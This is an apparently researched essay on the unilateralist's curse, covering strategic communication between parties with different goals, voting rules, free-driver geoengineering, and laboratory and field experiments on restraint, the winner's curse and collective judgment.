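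An agent who wants to act has a motive to decide that everyone who disagrees has different values, because it is easier to believe that a colleague is a coward than that he has noticed something important. Attributing disagreement to different values gives the agent an excuse to dismiss the others' judgment, just as believing himself to be the group's expert would.

A researcher deciding whether to publish work on a virus can ask colleagues why they abstained, to learn whether they disagree with her about facts or goals. If a colleague says that the virus is far more dangerous than she thought, and that he would publish if it were not, they disagree about facts. If he accepts her estimate of the danger and still objects, he probably weighs the outcomes differently. But she can rely on his answer only if he has no reason to distort it, and people with different goals often have one.

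### What people with different goals can tell one another

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range contains the truth.

A simple version of their model shows why. Suppose a virologist knows how dangerous a strain is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely beforehand. The laboratory's director wants restrictions exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the virologist wants them stricter by 0.1. Each person's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual restrictions and their own ideal.

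If the director believed any exact figure she gave, she would add 0.1 to the truth. He knows this, so he can't trust exact figures. She can credibly report only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. He responds to "below" with restrictions of 0.15 and to "above" with restrictions of 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, she wants restrictions of 0.4, which is equally far from both. She therefore prefers 0.15 when the danger is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so she has no reason to lie.

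If she wanted restrictions stricter by only 0.05, she could distinguish three ranges. If the difference were 0.25 or more, nothing she said would be informative, even though both want stricter rules for more dangerous strains.

Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that, under certain assumptions, the receiver does better the more alike the two sides' preferences are, provided they settle on the most informative equilibrium. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

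Groups that discuss a decision before voting face a similar problem. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) gives the example of three jurors who all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Each has one piece of evidence. Two cautious jurors will convict only if all three pieces point to guilt, while the third, bolder juror will convict if at least one does. They hold a straw poll before voting, and a conviction must be unanimous.

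Suppose the bolder juror's evidence points to innocence. His report can change the verdict only if both of the others have evidence of guilt. In that case he wants a conviction, so reasoning correctly about when his report matters leads him to claim falsely that his evidence points to guilt too.

As Austen-Smith and Feddersen explain, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* showed that a straw poll lets jurors with the same preferences share all their information under any voting rule. If jurors have different preferences and everybody knows it, no voting rule makes full honesty an equilibrium.

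Austen-Smith and Feddersen found that jurors can be more honest when they don't know one another's preferences. Under majority rule, a bold juror with evidence of innocence might exaggerate the evidence of guilt to persuade two cautious jurors to convict. But if the other two are also bold and also have evidence of innocence, his lie would cause a conviction that all three would regret. With evidence that is 75% accurate, their formula makes honesty an equilibrium if each juror thinks the chance that any other is cautious is between about 40% and 60%. With 90% accuracy, the range widens to between about 26% and 74%. Asking everyone to declare their biases before a discussion may therefore make it less honest.

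Under a unanimity rule, jurors can have reason to mislead each other even when they are uncertain about each other's preferences. A bold juror takes no risk by exaggerating the evidence of guilt, because he can still block the conviction himself if he later decides that the defendant is innocent. Austen-Smith and Feddersen proved that, under fairly general conditions, full honesty is possible under unanimity only if everyone knows that the members would never disagree once they had all the evidence.

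This theorem also applies to agents who can each publish alone, because secrecy then requires everyone's agreement. Now the cautious agents are the ones tempted to lie. A cautious scientist with a favourable signal can report an unfavourable one to keep her bolder colleagues quiet, and she can still publish if the discussion convinces her that she should. Her colleagues should therefore discount some of what she says about the danger. So even a modest difference in risk tolerance can make the most direct remedy for the curse, sharing what everyone knows, ineffective.

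The result depends on people being able to lie without anyone finding out. A scientist who has to show her data can leave some of it out, but cannot easily invent a result. People may also be more honest than the theory predicts. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2017) cites an experiment by Goeree and Yariv in which committee members with conflicting preferences still often told the truth.

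### Members with a personal stake in their own vote

Breitmoser and Valasek study a subtler difference in goals. Their committee members all want the same collective decision, but each also benefits personally from voting a particular way. For example, an expert advising a drug regulator may want to avoid blame for approving a drug that turns out to be dangerous, and a legislator may want to impress voters.

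Under majority rule, a member who benefits personally from voting a certain way can often get that benefit and still have the committee make the best decision. Suppose it would be best to approve a drug, but each expert would rather be on record as opposing it. An expert can overstate the evidence for the drug to persuade the others to approve it, then vote against it. If enough members do this, nobody can trust the discussion and the committee makes worse decisions. This strategy fails under a unanimity rule, because the drug is approved only if every member gives up the personal benefit. In Breitmoser and Valasek's model, unanimity always allows an equilibrium in which members report honestly and choose the best option for the committee.

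They also tested this in a laboratory experiment with two voting rules and two sizes of personal benefit. Under majority rule, between 20% and 26% of participants followed the free-riding strategy. Under unanimity, the estimated share was zero and groups made better decisions.

Unanimity is therefore the worst rule for honest discussion among the jurors, who disagree about which verdict the evidence justifies, so a veto makes it safe for them to lie. Unanimity is the better rule for Breitmoser and Valasek's members, who agree about the decision but want to avoid its personal burden, because it makes them share that burden equally.

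Two scientists who both want fame from the discovery are more like the committee under unanimity. Neither can publish and also benefit from secrecy, so neither gains by persuading the other to stay silent and then publishing, unless she values the fame more than the secrecy. But a personal stake still makes abstention harder to interpret. For example, if an expert always opposes approval to avoid blame, the others learn nothing from her opposition.

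### The free-driver problem

Different goals can produce too much action even if nobody makes a mistake. The economist Martin Weitzman described this as the free-driver problem in geoengineering, such as cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Geoengineering may be cheap enough for one country to carry out alone, so the country that wants the most cooling can set the temperature for everyone. Cutting emissions has a free-rider problem instead, because each country prefers to leave the expense to others.

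Suppose that five countries would like the planet to be cooler by 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5 degrees. Any of them can add cooling, and none can easily remove it. The fifth country will cool the planet by 1.5 degrees, although the others want 0.6 or less. This would happen even if all five had perfect climate models, because the fifth country has not overestimated the benefits and nothing it could learn from the others' restraint would change its mind.

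In this example, each country loses one unit for every degree by which the cooling falls short of its ideal, and three for every degree beyond it. At 1.5 degrees, the five together lose 14.4 units. Their combined loss is smallest at 0.2 degrees, where it is 2.5 units. A rule requiring three-quarters of the countries to approve each further increase would stop the cooling at 0.2 degrees, because four of the five want at least that much and only three want more. Weitzman proposed a supermajority rule of this general kind, in which the required majority depends on how much worse it is to do too much than too little.

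In Bostrom and colleagues' geoengineering case, nineteen of the twenty most technologically advanced nations decide against releasing particles, and the twentieth goes ahead because it thinks the benefits would exceed the costs. The nations could disagree because they have made different estimates of the same benefit or because they have different goals. If all twenty are estimating the benefit to the world, the nineteen refusals are strong evidence that the last nation is wrong. If each is estimating the benefit to itself, the refusals may show only that the last nation has a hotter climate. Real governments would probably weigh both benefits, and a government that wanted to go ahead might not know how much of the disagreement came from different goals.

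### Why the others have more reason to want rules

When goals differ, an agent that wants to act has less evidence that it is mistaken, and so less reason to defer for its own sake. But everyone else has more reason to want a rule that binds it. If it shared their goals, they could hope to restrain it by explaining the unilateralist's curse or showing it their evidence, and they could welcome any improvement in its judgment. An agent with different goals may fully understand the argument and still act, and greater ability may only make it better at getting what it wants at their expense.

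*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* classes the curse as a special case of a negative externality, a harm that somebody imposes on others without their consent. It points out that remedies for the curse don't automatically work for externalities in general. Conditional reasoning, for instance, helps an agent avoid harming its own goals. But when a factory owner already knows exactly how much his smoke harms the neighbours, they need a law or a tax rather than a better estimate of the harm.

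A rule can also help when agents share goals but reason poorly, and it need not be a ban. In the earlier example, the best threshold for five naive scientists is 1.16. A personal penalty worth 1.16 to anyone who acts would lead them to use that threshold without having to consider whether their own choice is decisive. If each also gained 0.5 from acting, the penalty would have to rise to 1.66. The curse does not justify a penalty for the free-driving country, and the size of any penalty there would have to reflect the harm to the other countries.

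Rules can also prevent waste. Bostrom and colleagues mention that when an action is reversible, agents who disagree may waste resources by repeatedly undoing what others have done. Agents with shared goals have a good chance of ending such a contest by comparing evidence, but agents who want different temperatures could go on heating and cooling the planet indefinitely.

A rule that restrains a group's members can be bad for people outside the group. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any one of whom could destroy it by withdrawing. The bosses may even believe that they are serving the common good. If each defers to the others about whether to leave, the cartel will last longer and everybody else will be worse off. Whistleblowers raise a similar worry, because their colleagues may all want to keep a secret that the public would want to know.

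### Reasons for restraint that do not need shared goals

An agent with no evidential reason to defer may still do better by making a deal. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes one organisation that wants to start a movement for AI rights and another that wants to lobby the United States Congress. Each thinks the other's plan would interfere with its own, and both would rather work patiently with technical experts than have both campaigns run at once, so they can agree that neither will go ahead. A would-be unilateralist might also give up one action in return for something it wants in another decision, or accept an improved version of the alternative.

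Such a deal needs something to keep both sides to it, because each organisation would most like to run its campaign while the other keeps its promise. Bargaining also tends to favour whoever can do well without an agreement. A country that could easily cool the planet alone, and that nobody could stop, would demand large concessions in return for restraint. Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, observe that theories which try to derive morality from instrumental rationality alone have struggled to find principles that are both uniquely rational and morally compelling. A bargain may give an agent a good reason to hold back, but no reason to do so by any particular amount or on fair terms.

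Reciprocity can enforce a bargain if the parties will meet again. Suppose two countries can repeatedly take an action that benefits the actor by 1 and harms the other by 2. If both always act, each loses 1 per round, and if both refrain, neither gains nor loses. A country that breaks the agreement gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round if the other retaliates from then on. Restraint is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least 50%.

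If one country is too powerful for the other to hurt, it gains 1 whenever it acts and has nothing to fear from retaliation. Reciprocity therefore restrains an agent less as its power grows relative to everybody else's. Reciprocity also does little to prevent a single irreversible action, such as releasing the details of a dangerous virus, unless the others can punish the agent in some other way.

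Other reasons for restraint don't weaken as an agent becomes more capable. Bostrom and colleagues describe an initiative that three agents could take and two favour, although it would affect millions of people, almost all of whom object. If everyone shared goals, the objections would matter because so many people might know something the two agents don't. If goals differ, the objections can still matter because these people will have to live with the result. Similarly, a patient may refuse an operation even if her surgeon is right that it would help, and greater skill doesn't give the surgeon a right to operate without her consent.

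Rights can also protect the person who acts. A patient who publishes her own medical records may upset her family, but she doesn't need their agreement. An appeal to rights therefore depends on whose decision it is, which may not be obvious for something like the temperature of the planet.

A legitimate authority can settle such questions, though philosophers disagree about what makes an authority legitimate. Bostrom and colleagues compare their norm of not acting alone with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. Raz holds that the usual way to show that somebody has authority over a person is to show that the person would better follow the reasons that apply to her by obeying than by judging for herself.

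If a biosafety committee's authority comes from its competence, most scientists have a reason to obey it, but a virologist whose judgment is better than the committee's has a weaker one. Her reason is weaker still if the committee pursues goals she has no reason to share. If the committee's authority comes instead from giving everyone affected an equal say, neither her expertise nor her different goals would exempt her.

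Scientists who disagree about what would make publication good may still agree on who should decide, because people can accept the same authority for different moral reasons. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a rule consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules that would have the best results if generally accepted, could regard a norm against acting alone as a genuine moral principle. Others could treat it as a guideline that helps them follow the principles they already hold.

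## Experiments: whether people hold back when any one of them can act

According to the theory, a scientist with a favourable signal should suppose that none of her colleagues has published, and lower her estimate of the paper's value accordingly. Experiments can test whether people do this and whether more capable or more experienced people do it better, but they can't show whether a rational agent ought to do it, because participants who ignore the advice may be making a mistake.

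### Acting too often

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people hold back when any one of them can act. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and laypeople played economic games. In each case, everyone who could impose an event on the group had the same goal but different information about whether the event would further it, so conflicts of interest can't explain the results.

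Participants often imposed an event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. But they also disliked the idea of being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, and this sometimes stopped them from imposing an event that looked desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. They did so less when only a few people could impose the event and those people knew that the stakes were high.

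People with responsible jobs are evidently still susceptible to the curse. But the professionals responded to scenarios while the laypeople played games, so we could learn little about how much professional experience helps by comparing the two groups.

The study is a working paper. Lewis (2025) still listed it as one in his CV that March, separately from the papers that journals had asked him to revise. His co-author Caviola lists it without a journal and with a different subtitle, "Unilateral decisions arise from failures of reasoning".

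### The box game

The fifth experiment was a game with two boxes, one of which contained a reward. Baldava describes the rules in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the game. The reward is equally likely to be in Box A or Box B. The group opens Box B if any member chooses it, and otherwise opens Box A. Each member receives a private signal that points to one box and has a strength between 51 and 100. A signal of strength 80 is right 80% of the time. Members choose in private, so nobody knows what the others have seen or done.

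The best action threshold is easy to derive if strength can take any value from 50% to 100%. (The calculations in this section are the author's own.) Suppose that each of n members chooses Box B only if the signal points there with a strength of at least t. A member then holds back with probability t² if the reward is in Box B, and with probability t(2 − t) if it is in Box A. A member whose signal is exactly at the threshold, and who assumes that nobody else has chosen Box B, should be indifferent between the boxes. This requires

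t/(1 − t) = [(2 − t)/t]^(n − 1).

The left side is the odds that the member's own signal gives in favour of Box B. The right side is how strongly the other members' inaction supports Box A. With two members, the solution is exactly two-thirds. Baldava fitted a formula for the equilibrium thresholds to data from Lewis and colleagues, and it gives values within about one percentage point of those below.

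| People able to choose Box B | Best threshold | Wrong box if everyone uses the best threshold | Wrong box if everyone uses 75% | Wrong box if everyone is naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 31% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| 3 | 74% | 18% | 18% | 30% |
| 5 | 82% | 14% | 17% | 38% |
| 10 | 89% | 11% | 24% | 47% |
| 20 | 93% | 7% | 36% | 50% |

A threshold of 75% is almost ideal for three people and far too low for 20. Someone who learned the right amount of caution in a small group would therefore have to relearn it in a larger one.

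Large groups can do very well in this game because at least one member is likely to have a nearly conclusive signal. If members act only on evidence that strong, a group of 20 errs only 7% of the time. The 15 scientists with yes-or-no signals lacked this advantage, so even with perfect reasoning they erred 30% of the time.

### Fear of blame as a substitute for reasoning

The reluctance to take sole responsibility can offset the curse, but it is a poor guide to how cautious a person should be. Baldava's version of the game offers a reward of either one cent or one dollar. The best threshold is the same for both, because a larger reward makes the two possible mistakes worse by the same amount. A participant who becomes more cautious only because a dollar is at stake is not responding to what the others' inaction implies. (Outside the game, higher stakes often do justify more caution, because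 the harm from a bad action may grow faster than the benefit from a good one.)

Fear of blame may also be strongest in small groups, which in theory need the least correction. If only two people can act, one who acts is quite likely to be solely responsible for the result. If 20 can act, others may well have acted too, so each can expect to share the blame. But the best threshold for acting rises from 67% for two people to 93% for 20. Lewis and colleagues found that aversion to responsibility reduced excessive action when few people could act.

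A small group can easily be too cautious. If two people each refused to choose Box B unless they were at least 90% confident, they would open the wrong box 34% of the time, compared with 25% if both were naive. They would almost never choose Box B wrongly, but they would miss the reward in about two-thirds of the cases where Box B contained it.

According to Baldava, one of the main remedies Lewis and colleagues suggest is to limit how many people can impose the event. This helps people who don't adjust to the size of the group. Twenty people with a threshold of 75% open the wrong box 36% of the time. If only three of them, picked at random, may choose Box B, the error rate falls to 18% without anyone reasoning better. But the other 17 people's evidence is not used, and a group of 20 that used the best threshold would do even better.

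### Wrong beliefs about others or a missing inference

Acting on weak evidence doesn't prove that a participant reasoned badly, because the right threshold depends on what she expects the others to do. In a group of five, she can rationally choose Box B with 55% confidence if she thinks the others would act only with more than 97% confidence, since their inaction would then reveal very little. But if she thinks the other four are naive, she should require almost 99% confidence, because their inaction would mean that none of them had even slight evidence for Box B.

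An experimenter can separate wrong beliefs about other people from a failure of inference by removing the other people. Charness and Levin (2009) did this in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, using a simplified version of a game about buying a company. In the original game, the company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and the owner accepts any offer at least that high.

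An offer of 60 loses the buyer 15 on average whenever the owner accepts, even though the average company is worth 50 to its owner and therefore 75 to the buyer. The owner accepts 60 only if the company is worth 60 or less to the owner, and companies in that range are worth 30 on average to the owner and 45 to the buyer. The same reasoning applies to every positive offer, so the buyer should offer nothing.

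Charness and Levin turned the game into a choice for one person, so participants did not have to predict an owner's behaviour, but they still overbid. Since participants could not have been misjudging another player's strategy, Charness and Levin concluded that people have trouble reasoning about what would be true if a future event occurred. A buyer has to consider what acceptance would imply about the company, much as a scientist has to consider what it would mean if nobody else published.

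In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) studied which part of this reasoning is hard by having participants vote alongside computers that followed known rules. For example, one person and two computers might vote on whether a hidden ball is red or blue, with the majority deciding. If the ball is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each computer is equally likely to vote red or blue. The person's vote matters only if the computers disagree, which can happen only if the ball is blue. She should therefore vote blue, even if red seemed more likely at first.

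Between 50% and 80% of participants failed to vote optimally, depending on the feedback they received. Experience and hints did not remove the problem. Participants could generally draw the right conclusion when they saw how the computers had voted, but they had trouble imagining an event that might not have happened and working out what they could infer from it.

This suggests that scientists might be more cautious if they could see their colleagues' decisions. A scientist who is told "Four colleagues have considered publishing this and declined" learns what has happened. If she is told to "suppose that all four have declined", she has to do the kind of hypothetical thinking that Esponda and Vespa found people struggle with. A perfectly rational scientist should respond the same way to both statements, provided that she already knows her colleagues have considered the question, the four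 judged independently, and she gives the supposition its full weight. The experiment concerned votes rather than dangerous discoveries, so we can only guess whether seeing refusals would work as well for scientists deciding whether to publish.

### Juries that needed a unanimous verdict

People sometimes behave much more as the theory predicts. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, tested groups of three and six in which each member had evidence that was 70% accurate. Under the unanimity rule, voting guilty despite evidence of innocence corresponds to staying silent despite a favourable signal.

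In the symmetric equilibrium without discussion, jurors with evidence of innocence should vote guilty 31% of the time in a group of three and 65% of the time in a group of six. Participants did so about 36% and 48% of the time. They held back more in the larger group than in the smaller one, but much less than the theory recommends for a group of six. In the group of three, they held back slightly more than it recommends.

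Participants voted against their evidence far less often under majority rule, so carelessness alone can't explain those votes. The result also doesn't show that each participant worked out the equilibrium, because a group average of 36% could combine some people who always followed their own evidence with others who rarely did.

The larger group's incomplete adjustment did surprisingly little harm, assuming that jurors with evidence of guilt always vote guilty and that guilt and innocence are equally likely.

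| How jurors with evidence of innocence vote in a group of six | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always for acquittal | 0.1% | 88% | 44% |
| For conviction 48% of the time, as participants did | 7% | 64% | 35% |
| For conviction 65% of the time, as in equilibrium | 19% | 48% | 34% |

Participants who voted as in the middle row would get most of the benefit of the best common strategy and convict far fewer innocent defendants than the equilibrium predicts. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* notes that the theory predicted individual votes in this experiment better than the groups' verdicts. A modest difference in how individuals vote can have a large effect on the verdict, because conviction requires six guilty votes.

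The jury results are more encouraging than those of Esponda and Vespa, although participants in both experiments had to consider when their vote would matter. Esponda and Vespa classified each participant's choices as optimal or not. The jury results are group averages, and a group can come close to an equilibrium rate of 31% even if only some of its members understand why they should hold back. That average may be little comfort to a laboratory with a dangerous finding, because one member who never holds back is enough to release it.

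### Whether ability and experience help

Experiments on the winner's curse also test whether better reasoners adjust for it more. In a typical laboratory auction, every bidder receives an equally reliable estimate of the same item's value, so differences in bidding can't come from some bidders having better evidence.

In *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects, and Ability Effects in Common Value Auction Experiments*, Casari, Ham and Kagel (2007) compared bidding with scores on the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance tests. Participants with higher scores were better at allowing for the likelihood that the winning bidder had overestimated the item's value, and were less likely to suffer the winner's curse. In this setting, they showed more restraint than lower-scoring participants on the same evidence.

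The finding concerns reasoning ability rather than expert knowledge, and it doesn't support the idea that an able person may ignore the unilateralist's curse. Even related training doesn't guarantee restraint, since economics and business students in the same experiment were more prone to the winner's curse than other students.

Experienced bidders usually do better than beginners, but Casari, Ham and Kagel found that this was partly because the worst bidders had left. Some went bankrupt during the experiment, and people who earned less were less likely to return for later sessions. Comparing beginners with the experienced bidders who remained would therefore overstate how much individuals had learned.

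Auctions remove bad bidders because they lose money on their own mistakes. Unilateralist situations may not remove people with poor judgment in this way. If a scientist wrongly publishes a dangerous finding, everyone suffers, and she may suffer no more than the colleagues who held back. She could even gain a reputation for boldness and get more opportunities to act alone.

What bidders do learn may not carry over to new conditions. In *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1986) found that experienced participants made profits in auctions with three or four bidders but lost money with six or seven. A bidder should allow for more overestimation when there are more rivals, just as people in the box game should set a higher threshold when more of them can act.

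Professional experience may not transfer to new settings either. In *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions* (1989), Dyer, Kagel and Levin gave a laboratory version of the task to construction executives who regularly bid for contracts. The executives fell for the winner's curse much as students did. Either they had been making the same mistake at work, or they relied there on familiar cues and rules of thumb that the laboratory removed.

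### Oil companies bidding with their own money

Evidence from real auctions suggests that organizations can behave much more rationally than laboratory participants. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, studied US government auctions of offshore oil and gas leases from 1954 to 1970. Nobody had yet drilled in the areas being leased, so each company had only its own uncertain estimate of what was there.

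Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter could compare the bids with the value of the oil and gas that companies later found. A company that ignored the winner's curse would have bid too much, given the average value of the tracts it won. The researchers found that bidding was consistent with the rational model. The firms apparently bid low enough to allow for a winner's estimate that tends to be too high.

The companies had advantages that participants in a one-hour experiment lack. They employed specialists, bid on many tracts and could learn from drilling results. A company that repeatedly overbid would also lose its own money, and might change its methods or stop bidding. It could therefore learn from its losses to bid sensibly, even if none of its managers could have explained why winning suggests that a bidder has overestimated a tract's value.

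A scientist with a dangerous finding can't count on learning this way, because such decisions are rare and, if she stays silent, she may never find out whether publishing would have been better. The oil companies' record is a good reason to expect restraint from agents who have made the same kind of decision many times and suffered from their errors. The laboratory experiments are probably the closer comparison for a first decision with irreversible results.

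## Experiments: whether groups defer to their more accurate members

In the jury and auction experiments, everyone's evidence was equally reliable, so no participant had reason to treat another as the better judge. In other experiments, people shared a payoff but differed in accuracy. People mostly deferred when they knew they had no evidence of their own. When two partners both had some evidence but one had better evidence, they found it much harder to give each opinion the right weight.

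### Voters who know that they know nothing

According to the theory of the swing voter's curse, uninformed voters should often abstain and leave the decision to informed voters who share their aims. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey tested this in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, the first laboratory study of the subject. They varied the share of partisans and the initial odds that each option was better, while controlling for how much the voters knew and how many there were.

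Participants behaved as if they understood the danger of cancelling out a better-informed vote. They didn't adjust for it completely, and some adjusted more than others. But turnout, margins of victory and the efficiency of the group's decisions came close to the theoretical predictions.

A committee can make far fewer mistakes if its uninformed members abstain. In one example, a committee of seven chooses between two options that are equally likely to be right, and each member has a 25% chance of learning which one is. If the uninformed members all vote at random, the committee chooses wrongly 24% of the time. If they all abstain, it chooses wrongly 7% of the time, because a coin toss decides when nobody is informed. If each uninformed member has a 10% chance of voting anyway, the error rate is 11%, so even imperfect deference brings most of the benefit. (Calculations in this section are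 the author's own unless credited to someone else.)

An uninformed member may need to abstain even if she thinks one option is probably better. Suppose everyone initially thinks the first option is 70% likely to be right, and the other uninformed members abstain. Her vote can change the result only if at most one of the other six members is informed. There is an 18% chance that none of them is informed, in which case her vote for the first option raises the committee's chance of being right from 50% to 70%. There is a 36% chance that exactly one is informed. In that case, her vote has a 30% chance of contradicting the informed member's, which would lower the committee's chance of being right from 100% to 50%. The expected loss is larger than the expected gain, so she should abstain. In this committee, she should vote only if she is more than 75% confident.

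Partisans change what an uninformed member should do. In this case, the odds are equal again, and two added voters always support the first option. If the uninformed members all abstain, the committee errs 30% of the time, because the informed members often can't outvote the partisans. If about a third of the uninformed members vote for the second option and the rest abstain, the error rate falls to 15%.

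The partisans also make the experiment a better test of whether people consider when their vote matters. Someone who merely felt that ignorant people should keep quiet would abstain with or without partisans. In theory, more of the uninformed should vote as the partisans' advantage grows. Turnout closely matched the theory in a design that varied the share of partisans, so modesty alone probably doesn't explain the result.

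A follow-up by the same researchers, *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* (2008), found similar results in committees three times as large, although slightly more people voted in ways the equilibrium did not predict.

In the theory, a voter either knows the answer or has no private evidence, and she knows which is true of her. A mediocre scientist has a harder decision because he has read the data and formed an opinion, and he has to work out whether a colleague's is better.

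### When two heads are worse than one

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, studied pairs in which both members had real evidence. Each person saw two displays, each lasting less than a tenth of a second, and said which one contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. If the two disagreed, they talked until they agreed on a joint answer. In most of the experiments, they were then told the right answer.

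The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, which is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of her errors. In the first experiment, the weaker member of each of the 15 pairs was more than half as sensitive as the stronger one. The pairs' joint answers were reliably better than the answers their stronger members gave alone.

In the second experiment, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to one or both members' displays on some trials. The 11 pairs still beat their better member when both members received the same amount of noise, but not reliably when only one received it. When one person was less than 40% as sensitive as the other, the pair usually did worse than the better member would have alone.

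Bahrami and colleagues explain this with a model in which partners tell each other only how confident they are. A person's confidence depends on how large the difference in contrast looked, divided by the standard deviation of her errors. When the partners disagree, they go with whoever is more confident. If their sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the pair's sensitivity is

(s₁ + s₂)/√2.

Adding the two confidence levels adds the sensitivities, but it also adds two independent sources of random variation, so the formula divides by √2. The pair does better than its stronger member only if the weaker one's sensitivity is more than about 41% (√2 − 1) of the stronger one's, which means his errors must be less than about 2.4 times as large as hers.

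An honest statement of confidence doesn't tell a partner how precise the estimate behind it is. Suppose the virologist estimates the value of publishing at −0.5, with errors of standard deviation 0.5, and her colleague estimates it at 3, with errors of standard deviation 2. If they started with no idea of the value, she should be 84% confident that publication is bad, and he should be 93% confident that it is good. If they followed whoever was more confident, they would publish. But if they combined their estimates with the correct weights, they would get −0.29 and a 73% chance that publication is bad. His 93% is correct given what he knows, but if the true value were anywhere near 3, her estimate would almost certainly have been much higher.

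*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* illustrates the same problem with two cricket umpires who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. One has a stronger impression of what happened, but the other's is more precise.

The next table compares four ways of forming a joint estimate. The figures are the standard deviations of the errors, so lower is better. The confidence column uses the formula from Bahrami and colleagues.

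| Standard deviations of the two members' errors | Better member alone | Equal average | Combined by confidence | Ideal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 and 2 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

A second opinion never makes the estimate worse if the two opinions are ideally weighted. If they are averaged equally, the result is worse than the stronger member's own estimate once the weaker member's errors are more than about 1.7 times as large. Sharing confidence can still help at a wider gap in accuracy than plain averaging can, because a weak judge who knows he is unsure can say so.

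Two further experiments tested whether the pairs needed to talk and whether they needed to learn the right answers. In one, 14 pairs learned each other's choices and then the right answer, but could not discuss their disagreements. They did no better than their more sensitive member. In the other, 11 pairs could talk but never found out whether they were right, and they still beat their more sensitive member. Partners of similar ability, then, gained more from hearing how sure the other person was about each decision than from knowing how often that person had been right before.

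The second experiment is weaker evidence about how people treat a partner they know to be worse, because the noise varied at random from trial to trial and nobody told the participants about it. They could not know whose opinion to discount on a given trial, so they may have done as well as they could.

### Treating unequal partners as equals

Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, tested whether people give more weight to the opinion of a more accurate partner. They used a similar visual task, estimated how much weight each participant gave to the partner's opinion, and compared it with the weight that would have been best for the pair. Participants in Denmark, Iran and China gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight, however much their accuracy differed. They still did so when the experimenters explicitly told them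 about the gap, and when they could earn money by being accurate as a pair.

According to *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making*, the bias leads the better partner to give the worse one's opinion too much weight, and the worse partner to give the better one's too little. This differs from the overconfidence in the survey of professors, most of whom thought they were better than average, because here the better judges deferred more than they should have.

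An experiment with testosterone suggests that giving people more confidence in their own judgment can make a group's decisions worse. "Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making" reports that, under testosterone, better members overcame the bias and relied more on their own opinions. Worse members also became more self-centred, and the pairs' losses outweighed their gains. Encouraging people to trust their own judgment therefore helps only if it reaches the more accurate members.

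The oxytocin study found tentative evidence of the opposite pattern, with better members giving way to their partners less often and worse members more often. But this effect appeared only in an exploratory analysis of the period from 49 to 60 minutes after participants took the hormone, so it needs replication.

People may treat their partners as equals for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review, suggests that doing so may avoid conflict or spread the responsibility for a difficult decision. The second explanation fits Lewis and colleagues' finding that people dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome. Partners may also lose track of who is better because their confidence ratings tend to converge over repeated trials, a tendency noted in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*.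 If the weaker partner learns to sound as sure as the stronger one, the stronger partner can no longer use that confidence to tell when the weaker one is guessing.

In a unilateralist situation, the weaker member's mistake does much more harm than the stronger member's. In the two-person threshold model, the virologist's errors might have a standard deviation of 0.5 and her colleague's a standard deviation of 2. If each assumes the other is equally accurate, she sets her threshold at 0.28 when the best value is 0.00, and he sets his at about 1.04 when the best value is 7.35.

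| Who knows the true difference in accuracy | Average gain per decision |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.311 |
| Only the virologist | 0.315 |
| Only her colleague | 0.346 |
| Both | 0.357 |

In the middle two rows, the person who knows the difference in accuracy responds as well as possible to the other's mistaken threshold. As before, most of the gain depends on the less accurate judge holding back, so he most needs to know the difference. But the participants who received explicit feedback about the difference still gave each other nearly equal weight.

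### The cost of treating everyone alike

These results count against the strong reading of the claim, on which everyone should defer to about the same degree. The participants shared a goal and could usually talk freely, but pairs with a wide gap in accuracy often did worse than their better member. The theory in the earlier sections predicts this loss of accuracy, and the experiments show that it occurs even when the gap is much smaller than that between an expert and a novice.

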